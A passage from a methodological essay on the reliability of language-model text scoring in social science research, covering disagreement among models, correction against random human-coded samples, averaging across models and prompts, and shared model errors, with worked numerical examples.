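The main objection to this view is that the study used weak models on vague concepts, which may exaggerate the problem. The seven models included gpt-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all far behind the best current systems. Boustanifar and Mansouri answer that large studies need cheap models, and that theirs are at least as capable as those in the published papers they review. That is a good defence when judging whether to trust those papers, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a model today.

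They therefore rescored 250 of the calls with newer models from OpenAI (gpt-5.6-terra) and Google (gemini-3.8-flash). These are the correlations between the scores from the two companies' models.

| Measure | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The specificity ratio improved greatly, while the gain in management clarity was small. The newer models' word totals ranged from about half the true figure to the full figure, and their ratios were closer to those of a conventional program that applies the counting rule. This suggests they had become more accurate as well as more alike.

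The test covers only two companies and three measures. The older pair had also agreed better than most (0.68 on clarity, against 0.53 for all pairs), so it poorly represents the models that had disagreed most. The results are correlations, so they cannot show whether the newer models' scores are at the same level. Strong models can differ a lot in level. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found a 3.6-fold gap between three frontier models' average scores for jobs' exposure to AI.

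The best evidence for the other half of the reply comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text is about taxes. They coded 100 texts per study themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same codebooks to 13 models. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models give different answers.

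In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, this figure averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.25 for texts on which they disagreed. The averages in the other seven studies were similar (0.085 and 0.239). Models therefore disagree mostly where people do, which suggests that the text or the codebook often causes the disagreement.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one unclear codebook. Agreement among the human coders, on a scale like kappa's, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several of the recent models agreed with the coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions, including Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size and from the same family as the model that gave Best Buy's tariff discussion a zero. These results support both parts of the reply, that a clear rubric helps and that the model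 must be able to follow it. The main limitation is that yes-or-no answers cannot show whether models use a 0-to-1 scale in the same way, and differences in how they use it caused much of the trouble with the earnings calls.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also used another test of whether ambiguity explained the models' disagreement. If the models disagreed because a call was unclear, analysts and investors should have disagreed about it too. But calls with more disagreement among the models were not followed by more varied or less accurate analyst forecasts, wider gaps between buying and selling prices, heavier trading or more volatile returns. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with human coders, because the researchers averaged disagreement over all thirteen measures, and investors have little reason to trade on whether a manager's remarks about teamwork were ambiguous. The specificity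 ratio supports their view better, because the rule was explicit and the word totals were plainly wrong.

Ambiguity and model error can also occur in the same texts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared the majority vote of GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts' labels for 825 utterances. The vote matched the experts less often as disagreement among the three models increased. In a separate test, labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company, so a second model from the same company is a poor check on the first.

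### Which model is wrong

When models score the same call differently, at least one score is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. One of the seven models could have scored every call perfectly, and the average correlation could still have been low. Boustanifar and Mansouri accept this and make no claim about which model is best.

Agreement is no proof of accuracy either. In Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, each score is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error specific to one model. For amounts, subtracting one model's score from another's gives:

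score A − score B = A's own error − B's own error

Comparing models can reveal only the errors they do not share, because the true value and the shared error cancel out.

Gun, an accounting researcher, had four models search 15,600 annual reports by US companies for numerical limits in loan conditions, such as a cap on debt of four times earnings. Gun gave each model the same selected passages and rules. When Gun also counted limits found in attached loan agreements, the share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 20–22%. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points, so that measure alone would have given little sign of the effect.

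Gun then had two stronger models read a sample of the reports in full and resolved their disagreements by hand. About 5% of the reports that none of the four models had flagged stated a limit. All 16 misses in the main sample came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages the software had selected for them. Gun estimates that all four models missed one in eight of the reports that stated a limit.

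## The view that scores are usable once corrected against human coding

Gun found the missed loan limits only by checking a sample of reports more thoroughly than the four models had. Some econometricians want every study that relies on model scores to include a similar check. People carefully code a random sample of the texts. The researcher then measures how far the model's scores are from those codes and removes that error from the final estimate. The choice of model then matters much less, because a poor model makes the result less precise but doesn't systematically push it up or down.

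Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out this position for economists, and Dell and Rambachan develop it in their review. They compare the problem to one from the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of regressions and report the ones they liked. Economists responded with research designs that left less room for such choices. Dell and Rambachan think a random validation sample can do something similar for the choice of model and prompt.

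The method is much older than language models. Statistical agencies have long used small, expensive samples to correct cheap census data, and survey statisticians call the simplest version the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to machine-learning predictions of any kind. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text labels in social science, under the name design-based supervised learning.

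### Correcting a share

Suppose a public body has 10,000 texts and wants to know what share of them complain about cost. Let m be the model's score for a text (1 if it flags a complaint, 0 if not) and h the code that a careful person would give. For every text, h = m + (h − m), so the same is true of the averages:

average of h = average of m + average of (h − m)

The model has scored every text, so the first average on the right is known. Finding the second exactly would mean coding all 10,000 texts by hand, but a random sample can estimate it:

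corrected share = average model score over all texts + average of (human code − model score) in the validation sample

In this invented example, people code 500 texts at random and flag 24% of them.

| | Flagged in all 10,000 | Flagged in the 500 | People's share in the 500 | Correction | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 31% | 24% | −7 points | 23% |
| Model B | 45% | 46% | 24% | −22 points | 23% |

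The two models' shares were 15 points apart before the correction and are the same after it. The corrected share is 23% rather than 24% because both models flag a slightly higher share of texts in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many complaints. Real models' corrected shares would rarely match exactly, but they would differ only by chance.

### How precise the corrected share is

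The 500 texts are a matter of luck, so the corrected share needs a margin of error. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this formula for a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples:

corrected share ± 1.96 × √( V(h − m)/n + V(m)/N )

V is the variance, n is the number of coded texts (500) and N is the number of scored texts (10,000). The formula assumes that the two sets are separate. If the 500 are among the 10,000, the margin is slightly smaller. The first term matters most because n is much smaller than N. It depends on how much the model's errors vary from text to text, so a better model gives a narrower interval.

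Suppose model A disagrees with the coders on 55 of the 500 texts, wrongly flagging 45 and missing 10. Then V(h − m) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average error, or 0.11 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105. Model B wrongly flags 130 and misses 20, so its V(h − m) is 0.30 − 0.22² ≈ 0.252.

| Estimate | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Model A, corrected | 23% | ±3.0 points |
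| Model B, corrected | 23% | ±4.5 points |
| The 500 human codes alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest interval, about 29% to 31%, but that interval is probably well above the true share. Model B's errors vary so much that the public body would have done better to use the 500 human codes alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving a poor model less weight:

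corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (model's share overall − model's share in the sample)

If λ is 1, the correction is the same as before, and if λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human codes. The best value depends on how closely the model's scores follow the human codes, and the researcher can estimate it from the sample. For model B it is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 23.7% with a margin of ±3.4 points, slightly narrower than with the human codes alone. For model A it is about 0.65, and the margin falls to ±2.6 points.

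Another way to express the gain is to ask how many human codes would have been equally precise without a model. Dell and Rambachan cite a formula for this, in which N is the total number of texts and ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the human codes:

effective number of codes = n × N ÷ ( n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²) )

The correlation is 0.74 for model A and 0.42 for model B, so the 500 human codes give about as much precision as 1,030 would alone when combined with A's scores, and about as much as 600 when combined with B's. Scoring more texts adds little. With unlimited texts, the 500 codes would be equivalent to about 1,100 using model A, compared with about 2,600 using a model with a correlation of 0.9. A researcher who wants more precision should therefore usually pay for a better model or more human codes before collecting more texts.

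### Why the model's bias cancels out

The general version of the correction lets some texts have a higher chance of selection than others. Let π be the chance that people code a particular text. Its corrected score is then

m + (h − m)/π if people code it, and m if they do not

and the corrected share is the average of these scores over all the texts. In the example π is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so each error in the sample counts 20 times, and the result is 23% again.

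If the model wrongly flags a text, m = 1 and h = 0. There is a 95% chance that nobody codes the text and its score stays at 1, and a 5% chance that somebody does and its score becomes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. The average score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the human code. The average equals h for any values of m and h, because a correction of 20 × (h − m) applied 5% of the time adds h − m on average, and m + (h − m) = h.

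The model's score has dropped out, so how the model produced it doesn't matter. This is the core of the proof by Egami and colleagues, which requires only that the researcher knows each π and that none is zero. The researcher doesn't have to understand the model or assume that its errors are random, which is a great advantage when the model has billions of parameters and undisclosed training data.

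Unequal chances of selection are useful when the thing being counted is rare. A researcher could code 20% of the texts that contain words like "price" or "afford" and 2% of the rest, then count each error 5 times in the first group and 50 times in the second. Coding only the texts with those words would not work, because the others would have no chance of selection and the model may make different errors on them. Dell and Rambachan suggest sampling more heavily from texts on which several models disagree, since those are harder to score correctly.

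Researchers should not fit the model and prompt to the same human codes they later use to correct the scores. If they rewrite a prompt until its scores match the validation sample, the errors in that sample will be smaller than the errors elsewhere. Egami and colleagues, who train a second statistical model to improve on the language model's labels, avoid this problem by splitting the coded texts into five parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other four. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the validation sample both to choose the best model and prompt and to correct the estimate. With a few hundred codes and dozens of prompts, choosing on a separate set of texts would be safer.

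### Correcting a regression

Most researchers want to estimate more than a share, such as a difference between groups. In the earlier grant example, the model gave polished writing extra points, which created a false gap of 0.2 points between large and small institutions. If experts score a random sample of the summaries, the funder can estimate the model's average error for each group and subtract the difference between those errors from the measured gap.

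Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to regressions in which the score is the outcome. The researcher regresses the scores on the variables of interest, then regresses the errors (m − h) on the same variables in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (The formula in their main text mistakenly has a plus sign, but the one in their appendix correctly has a minus.) The calculation is slightly different when the scores are an explanatory variable.

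Even highly accurate scores can need this correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

### Tests on headlines and bills

Ludwig and colleagues first measured how much uncorrected results depend on the model and prompt. They asked five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, whether financial headlines from 2019 were good, bad or neutral news for the company. They then used the labels to explain the company's later share returns. For returns over ten days, the median coefficient on a positive label was 0.64, but the 5th percentile of the 45 results was −1.58 and the 95th was 1.19. Statistical significance also varied.

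These changes of sign are less striking than they seem, because the regression also included each model's rating of the news's importance and let the effect of a positive label vary with that rating. The coefficient on the label alone is therefore not the full effect of good news, and some of the spread may come from differences in how the models rated importance.

The second test is easier to interpret. Four models labelled the policy topic of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, again with various prompts, and the researchers related five topics to three features of the bill: its sponsor's party, its sponsor's ideology and whether it began in the Senate. Democratic sponsorship raised the chance of a health label by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points (the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results). For a government operations label, the range was −1.4 to +0.3 points. This was the only one of the 15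 combinations of topic and feature whose range clearly included both positive and negative values. For these bills, the choice of model and prompt often changed the size of an estimate severalfold but seldom reversed its direction.

Trained people had already coded every bill, so Ludwig and colleagues could check the correction against a known answer. They drew 5,000 bills, used the human codes for only 250 of them to correct the estimate, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, feature, model and prompt. The table shows the coverage of the 95% intervals. "Low" is the 5th percentile, so one regression in twenty had coverage that low or lower.

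| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, low | Corrected, median | Corrected, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The correction removed almost all of the differences between the models, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o's uncorrected intervals were nearly as good as the corrected ones in the median regression but much worse in some others, and without human codes a researcher can't tell which kind of regression they have.

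With 125 human codes, median coverage after correction fell to about 90%, and with 500 it rose to about 94%. Ludwig and colleagues consider 125 to 250 codes enough for substantial benefits. That seems right for 250, but 125 is a little optimistic for anyone who needs a true 95% interval. For GPT-4o, correction with 125 codes lowered median coverage from 92% to 89%, although it raised the low figure from 63% to 85%.

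The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human codes alone. This advantage disappeared when people coded 1,250 of the 5,000 bills, since those codes were informative enough without the model. It may also be smaller on unpublished texts. Given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 of the 10,000 word for word, so its training data probably included many of them. This exposure doesn't bias the correction, but it may have made the labels unusually accurate.

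Egami and colleagues ran their tests with a much weaker model, Flan-UL2, which is open and now very old. They used it to estimate how common various categories were in datasets of about 500 texts, with 100 human codes in each. The typical error below is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, human codes alone | Typical error, corrected |
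|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 1% | 96% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 95% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

After correction, the intervals were sound on all three tasks, even though the model was little better than chance at detecting toxicity. On that task, the corrected estimate came almost entirely from the human codes. On emotion, the uncorrected scores were slightly closer to the truth than the corrected ones because the model's mistakes happened to largely cancel. Correction therefore protects against model errors but reduces precision somewhat, even when the scores turn out not to need it.

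### What the correction cannot fix

The correction assumes that the human codes are right. Suppose the coders in the first example missed a fifth of the complaints they should have flagged. The true share in the sample would be 30%, and correcting model A against perfect codes would give 29%. Model A's original 30% would have been nearly right, and the correction to 23% would have made it less accurate.

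Dell and Rambachan reply that validation does not assume people are better than models. They want an explicit written criterion that others can inspect and criticise, and human codes are useful because the coders apply it openly. Administrative records or scientific instruments can serve the same purpose. This is a good answer to the complaint that human judgement is arbitrary, but it doesn't help if the coders apply the criterion badly. Dell and Rambachan accept that nobody can correct arbitrary errors in the scores with codes that also contain arbitrary errors, and they advise coding a modest sample very carefully instead of a large one quickly. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) is about imperfect codes.

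The sample must also be random and come from the texts under study. The model may make different errors on the first 500 replies to arrive, or on 500 short ones that are quick to read, than on the rest. Egami and colleagues assume that all the texts are available at the start, so a sample from the first week of a consultation can't be used to correct the scores of replies from a campaign that begins in the third week. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the researcher should score everything again with one version. The human codes remain valid and can correct the new scores too, so they stay useful for longer than any set of model scores.

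Ludwig and colleagues argue that the correction also removes much of the temptation to search for a convenient model or prompt, because all the corrected results are estimates of the same number. They match that number on average, but each still contains some random error, so a researcher who computes 45 corrected estimates and reports the most striking one can still mislead. It is best to choose the model and prompt before looking at the result.

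The correction widens the intervals around estimates, so researchers find fewer false effects but miss more real ones. Combining several models' scores before the correction can recover some of the lost precision.

The most important limit for public bodies is that the method corrects totals but not individual scores. At the rate found in the sample, about 900 of model A's 3,000 flags are wrong, and the corrected share of 23% doesn't show which ones. The corrected score of −19 in the earlier example makes sense only as part of an average. A funder can use this method to report how much public benefit its applicants promise, but not to decide which of them should get a grant.

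### Working without a random sample

People can usually judge what a text says by reading it, so when a study has no validation sample, the reason is often cost or time. Ludwig and colleagues advise collecting a small sample anyway. They reject the argument that a model is now accurate enough to make no relevant errors, and the assumption that different prompts or models make independent errors that cancel out.

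Dell and Rambachan offer more help when that is impossible. One option is to use codes from another place or time, which requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. Suppose the funder had people code its summaries last year but not this year. Last year half of the summaries promised a public benefit, and the model flagged 80% of those and 10% of the others. This year it flags 31% of all summaries.

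If the model's error rates have stayed the same, the true share s must satisfy 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.31, which gives 30%. Dell and Rambachan call this assumption measurement stability. Their alternative, outcome stability, assumes that flagged and unflagged summaries promise a benefit at the same rates as before. Last year those rates were 89% and 18%, which would make this year's share 0.31 × 0.89 + 0.69 × 0.18, or about 40%.

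The same data therefore support two different answers. If the applicants have changed but the model and rubric have not, measurement stability is more plausible, because outcome stability partly carries over last year's higher share. If the provider has updated the model, both assumptions may be unreliable. Dell and Rambachan note that existing benchmarks show how accuracy falls in new settings, but not which of these two relationships still holds.

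Another option is to compare at least three models. If each is better than chance and their errors are independent, researchers can estimate every model's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without any human codes. But models share much of their training data, and some companies train new models on the output of others, so their errors tend to coincide. Dell and Rambachan describe a compromise in which researchers allow for a limited amount of shared error, based on how often models fail together on tasks with known answers. This gives a range of estimates and a figure for how much shared error would overturn the conclusion.

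Correcting scores against human coding doesn't help if the concept is too vague for the researcher to describe what a correct code would be. Ludwig and colleagues object to defining such a concept as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which would make the scores correct by definition. They argue that every new model would then create a new concept and perhaps call for a new study. And if 60% of the models and prompts indicated a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, the definition would give no reason to prefer either answer. For vague concepts, they recommend using several different measures instead of trusting any single one.

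## The view that scores should be averaged and reported as a range

Some researchers would use several measures for every concept, however clear the concept is. They treat a score as one draw from the many that other runs, prompts and models could have produced, so they take several draws, average them and report the spread. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, two political scientists, argue for this in a chapter of a forthcoming book. They also want researchers to correct the scores against human codes, so their proposal mostly adds to the previous one.

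### Replicating a distribution

A language model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think it is unreasonable to expect a replication to reproduce every label. They ask only that it recover the same distribution of results. They propose that researchers run the task several times, report the average and the spread, and set a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations. A replication succeeds if its results fall within that margin.

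Google's open model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs of a task on political advertising. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a replication should score between 0.511 and 0.515. The runs were very consistent, but an F1 of 0.51 is mediocre, and more runs would not improve it.

Two runs can also have the same F1 but mislabel different texts, and a few different labels can change a regression coefficient. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore want replications to also compare the labels of individual texts and the downstream estimates. This standard covers one model with one prompt. Another reasonable choice of model would probably score outside Gemma's narrow range, so they also recommend running several models.

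### The arithmetic of averaging

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several markers, shows how much averaging helps. It splits the variation in scores by source and divides each unwanted part by the number of models, prompts or runs in the average. For an average over n models:

reliability for rankings = T ÷ (T + R/n)

reliability for levels = T ÷ (T + P/n + R/n)

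T is the transcript share, P the provider share and R the remainder that Boustanifar and Mansouri found in the earnings-call scores. P appears only in the second formula because it does not affect rankings. The reliability for rankings is roughly the expected correlation between the average of n models and the average of n other models.

As an illustration, these are the results for an imaginary measure with their average shares (34.4, 33.4 and 32.2).

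| Models averaged | Reliability for rankings | Reliability for levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

This is a little too optimistic, because averaging the shares first hides the weakest measures. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated the reliability of the seven-model average separately for each measure, and the mean was 0.84 for rankings and 0.72 for levels. Ten of the thirteen measures reached 0.80 for rankings, but only five did for levels. Sentiment was reliable for both (0.97 and 0.95), uncertainty only for rankings (0.90 and 0.65), and the specificity ratio for neither (0.49 and 0.22).

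Under the second formula, sentiment would need 2 models to reach 0.80 for levels, uncertainty 16 and integrity 28. Few researchers could find 28 independently developed models, so a better rubric would probably improve the integrity measure more than a larger ensemble would.

### Where extra scores help most

Kishore applies the same method to prompts and runs, using simulated ratings of 120 short texts written by English learners. Real models may behave differently, but the example shows how to compare designs.

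| Prompts | Models | Runs | Scores per text | Reliability for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

The reliability of a single score is 0.74 when other models and prompts count as reasonable alternatives, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to about 0.80. Many studies would report just the agreement between repeated runs of one model and prompt, which was higher, at about 0.93 on a scale similar to kappa.

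Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern in real scores when three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judging model and its interactions with the answers and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated average. Prompt wording by itself and repeated runs each accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

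Most published margins of error don't account for the choice of model and prompt. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the margins should have been two to three times as wide. Scoring more texts makes the problem worse, because the usual margin keeps shrinking while the error from relying on one model stays the same. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single model and prompt contained the average of all the models and prompts only 78% of the time.

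Averaging also brought the scores closer to human judgement. When models rated the Arena answers from 1 to 5, a single model and prompt agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time, and the average of three models and five prompts agreed 72.5% of the time. When the models compared the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Other tasks need a different design. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once, to find out which factors contribute most of the variance before paying for the full study.

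### Specification curves

Researchers can use a specification curve to show how much the result depends on each choice, which an average does not show. They repeat the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them with their confidence intervals. A grid underneath marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see, for example, whether the negative estimates all come from one model.

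Often there is no such simple pattern. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots the estimates from 4,392 analyses that AI agents ran on survey data about immigration and welfare. Some were positive and others negative, and no single choice in the analysis fully separated the two groups.

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, drew such curves for prompts and models. They had six models answer three questions from a US election survey as simulated voters, using 600 specifications that varied the model, the persona, the wording and several other features. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the same direction in 95% of specifications for two questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for about 2.5 times as much variance as the choice of model, but on the other two questions the model mattered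 most. This is a good reason to vary both the prompt and the model, although simulating voters is a different task from scoring texts.

The simulated gaps were also 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones on the better-posed questions. The direction of the gaps was very robust, but averaging the specifications would not have corrected their exaggerated size.

### A sensitivity analysis for a policy figure

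Suppose the grant funder from the earlier example will reserve money for small institutions if their proposals score, on average, less than 0.20 points below those from large institutions on public benefit. It chooses four models from different companies, writes five prompts with the same rubric and runs each combination three times, which gives 60 scores for each of the 2,000 summaries.

The funder should write down the models, prompts, cut-off and method of averaging before it sees any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports 2,430 defensible set-ups for testing whether an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates, as it does people's. The measured effect ranged from negative to stronger than in typical human studies, so a researcher who chose a set-up after seeing the results could have supported almost any conclusion.

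These are the funder's invented results. Each figure is the gap between large and small institutions, averaged over the three runs.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Model C | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Model D | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

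The funder could report that the average gap is 0.17 points, with a range from 0.06 to 0.30, and that 14 of the 20 combinations support reserving the money. It should add that five of the six exceptions come from model D. The 14 out of 20 figure does not mean there is a 70% chance that the decision is right, because the combinations are not independent and were not drawn at random. The funder should also give an ordinary margin of error for each gap, because the number of summaries is limited.

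If the funder has to save money, it should reduce the number of runs first. With the variances in Kishore's simulation, using four models and five prompts gives rankings a reliability of 0.95 whether each combination is run once or three times.

The result also depends on which models the funder includes. If it had replaced model C with a second version of model D that had the same gaps, the average would have been 0.21 and the funder would have made the opposite decision. Dropping model D after seeing the table would be just as arbitrary. Experts could score a random sample of summaries, as Dell and Rambachan recommend, to find out whether model D or the other three models follow the rubric more closely.

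Kishore also describes the option of declaring the chosen models to be the measuring instrument. In the simulation, this raises reliability with three models and four prompts from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreement with other models no longer counts as error. The figure then applies only to the judgement of those models, and a public body that takes this option should say so.

Choosing which prompts to include requires similar care. Kishore advises researchers to settle the rubric first, then write six to ten wordings and have two experts confirm that they ask the same thing. In Messing's multiple-choice test, one of five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded this prompt, and the remaining prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised that share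 to 70%. Excluding it was sensible, but the difference shows that one faulty prompt can determine how wide a reported range is.

### What researchers disclose

Readers can judge such choices only if researchers report them. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, which together included 50 measurement tasks.

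| What the authors reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 26 | 48 |
| The prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Temperature or similar settings | 11 | 26 |
| What they did with unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How they turned replies into scores | 4 | 6 |

The figure for models overstates how well papers reported them, because authors often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. They mostly justified their choice by the model's reputation or its success in other research. One paper called its model "the most widely used and often best-performing LLM available". Authors justified prompts by pointing to instructions for human coders, earlier papers or tests of a few alternatives.

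In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers referred to the concept only by a word or short phrase, and in 8 they reported no validation. These papers were among the first of their kind, so practice may have improved since. But they appeared in prestigious journals, and Desai and colleagues reasonably worry that later researchers will copy them.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to report the exact model version, the settings, the date of use, the full prompt, the number of runs and a summary of the other prompts they tried. They accept that this would not stop someone from searching for a prompt that gives a convenient result, but it would let others rerun the analysis with different choices.

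### When models make the same mistakes

Averaging works best when the models' errors are independent. If each model's errors have variance σ² and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then:

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the scores of seven models removes 86% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 43% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging could not remove more than half of the variance, however many models were used.

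Reliability figures treat errors that the models share as real differences between texts, so they can't reveal those errors, and neither can Gun's comparisons between models. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making all the models favour longer answers. The models' average scores correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings and had almost the same mean, so they passed the usual checks. But for every 9.5 extra words, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human ratings did. Kishore could detect this only by checking whether the difference between the two sets of ratings varied with length.

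Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured shared errors in real data. For each pair of models, they took the texts that at least one model had misclassified and calculated the share that both had misclassified. They compared chat models with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they trained on hand-coded examples.

| | Pairs of chat models | A chat model and RoBERTa | Expected if errors were unrelated |
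|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility in tweets by members of Congress | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Foreign threats in newspaper articles | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All five chat models misclassified the same 40% of the articles that human coders had marked as conveying a threat. RoBERTa classified more than half of those articles correctly, but the chat models would have outvoted it in a majority vote of all six.

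Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise against automatic averaging. They recommend using the best model and reporting the comparison if the models fail on the same texts. They suggest combining models that fail on different texts, provided that the combination does better on hand-coded texts.

They also ran a regression on each of three datasets to see whether the choice of model changed the result. In the newspaper data and a set of campaign advertisements, it changed the size of the estimate but not its sign. In the congressional tweets, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats when humans did the coding. They were more uncivil than Democrats under all ten combinations of chat model and prompt, and eight of those results were statistically significant.

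This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a range alone. A sensitivity analysis over those ten combinations would have shown the same sign every time, and readers would have taken the sign as settled. RoBERTa's estimate was close to the one from the human codes, but it was trained on the same coders' work, so it would probably have reproduced any bias they had. Either the chat models share an error about the parties or the coders do, and agreement among the chat models doesn't show which.

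For this reason, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera combine models with human coding in a "stacked ensemble". They fit a regression on hand-coded texts to estimate how much weight to give the labels from each of three open models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral). A model that adds nothing gets little weight, whereas a simple average would weight all three equally. The regression turns each text's three labels into a probability, which they then correct against a random sample of human codes, as in the previous section.

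When 10% of the tweets were hand-coded for the correction, the ensemble's confidence interval was 23% narrower than the best single model's. This gain is useful because researchers cannot know in advance which model will be best. But the interval was only about as narrow as one from the human codes alone, so the models added very little information. On the other two datasets, the ensemble's advantage over the best single model was smaller.

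The test also favoured the ensemble, because it used half of the roughly 2,900 tweets to fit the weights and only about 140 others for the correction. Anyone with 1,400 hand-coded tweets could get a more precise estimate by analysing those directly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say one small random sample can be used for both the weights and the correction if researchers split it as Egami and colleagues did. That is plausible because there are only three weights to fit, but their experiment did not test it.

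## How far rewording the prompt or repeating the run moves the scores

The number of prompts and runs a researcher should average depends on how much each changes the scores. For prompts, published results seem to conflict. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, worded one simple task in 20 ways, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, translated their prompts into Turkish or German and back into English. For prompts without worked examples, this changed the accuracy of each of the four models by less than one percentage point.

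Both results can be right. Liu's prompts named the categories without explaining them, while Çelebi and Penczynski's contained more than 1,000 words of definitions and background. When a prompt doesn't explain its categories, any word in it may affect how the model interprets them. The studies also used different models and measured stability differently.

### Two measures of stability

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat each run or each paraphrase of a prompt as if it were a separate human coder. Their Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of coders:

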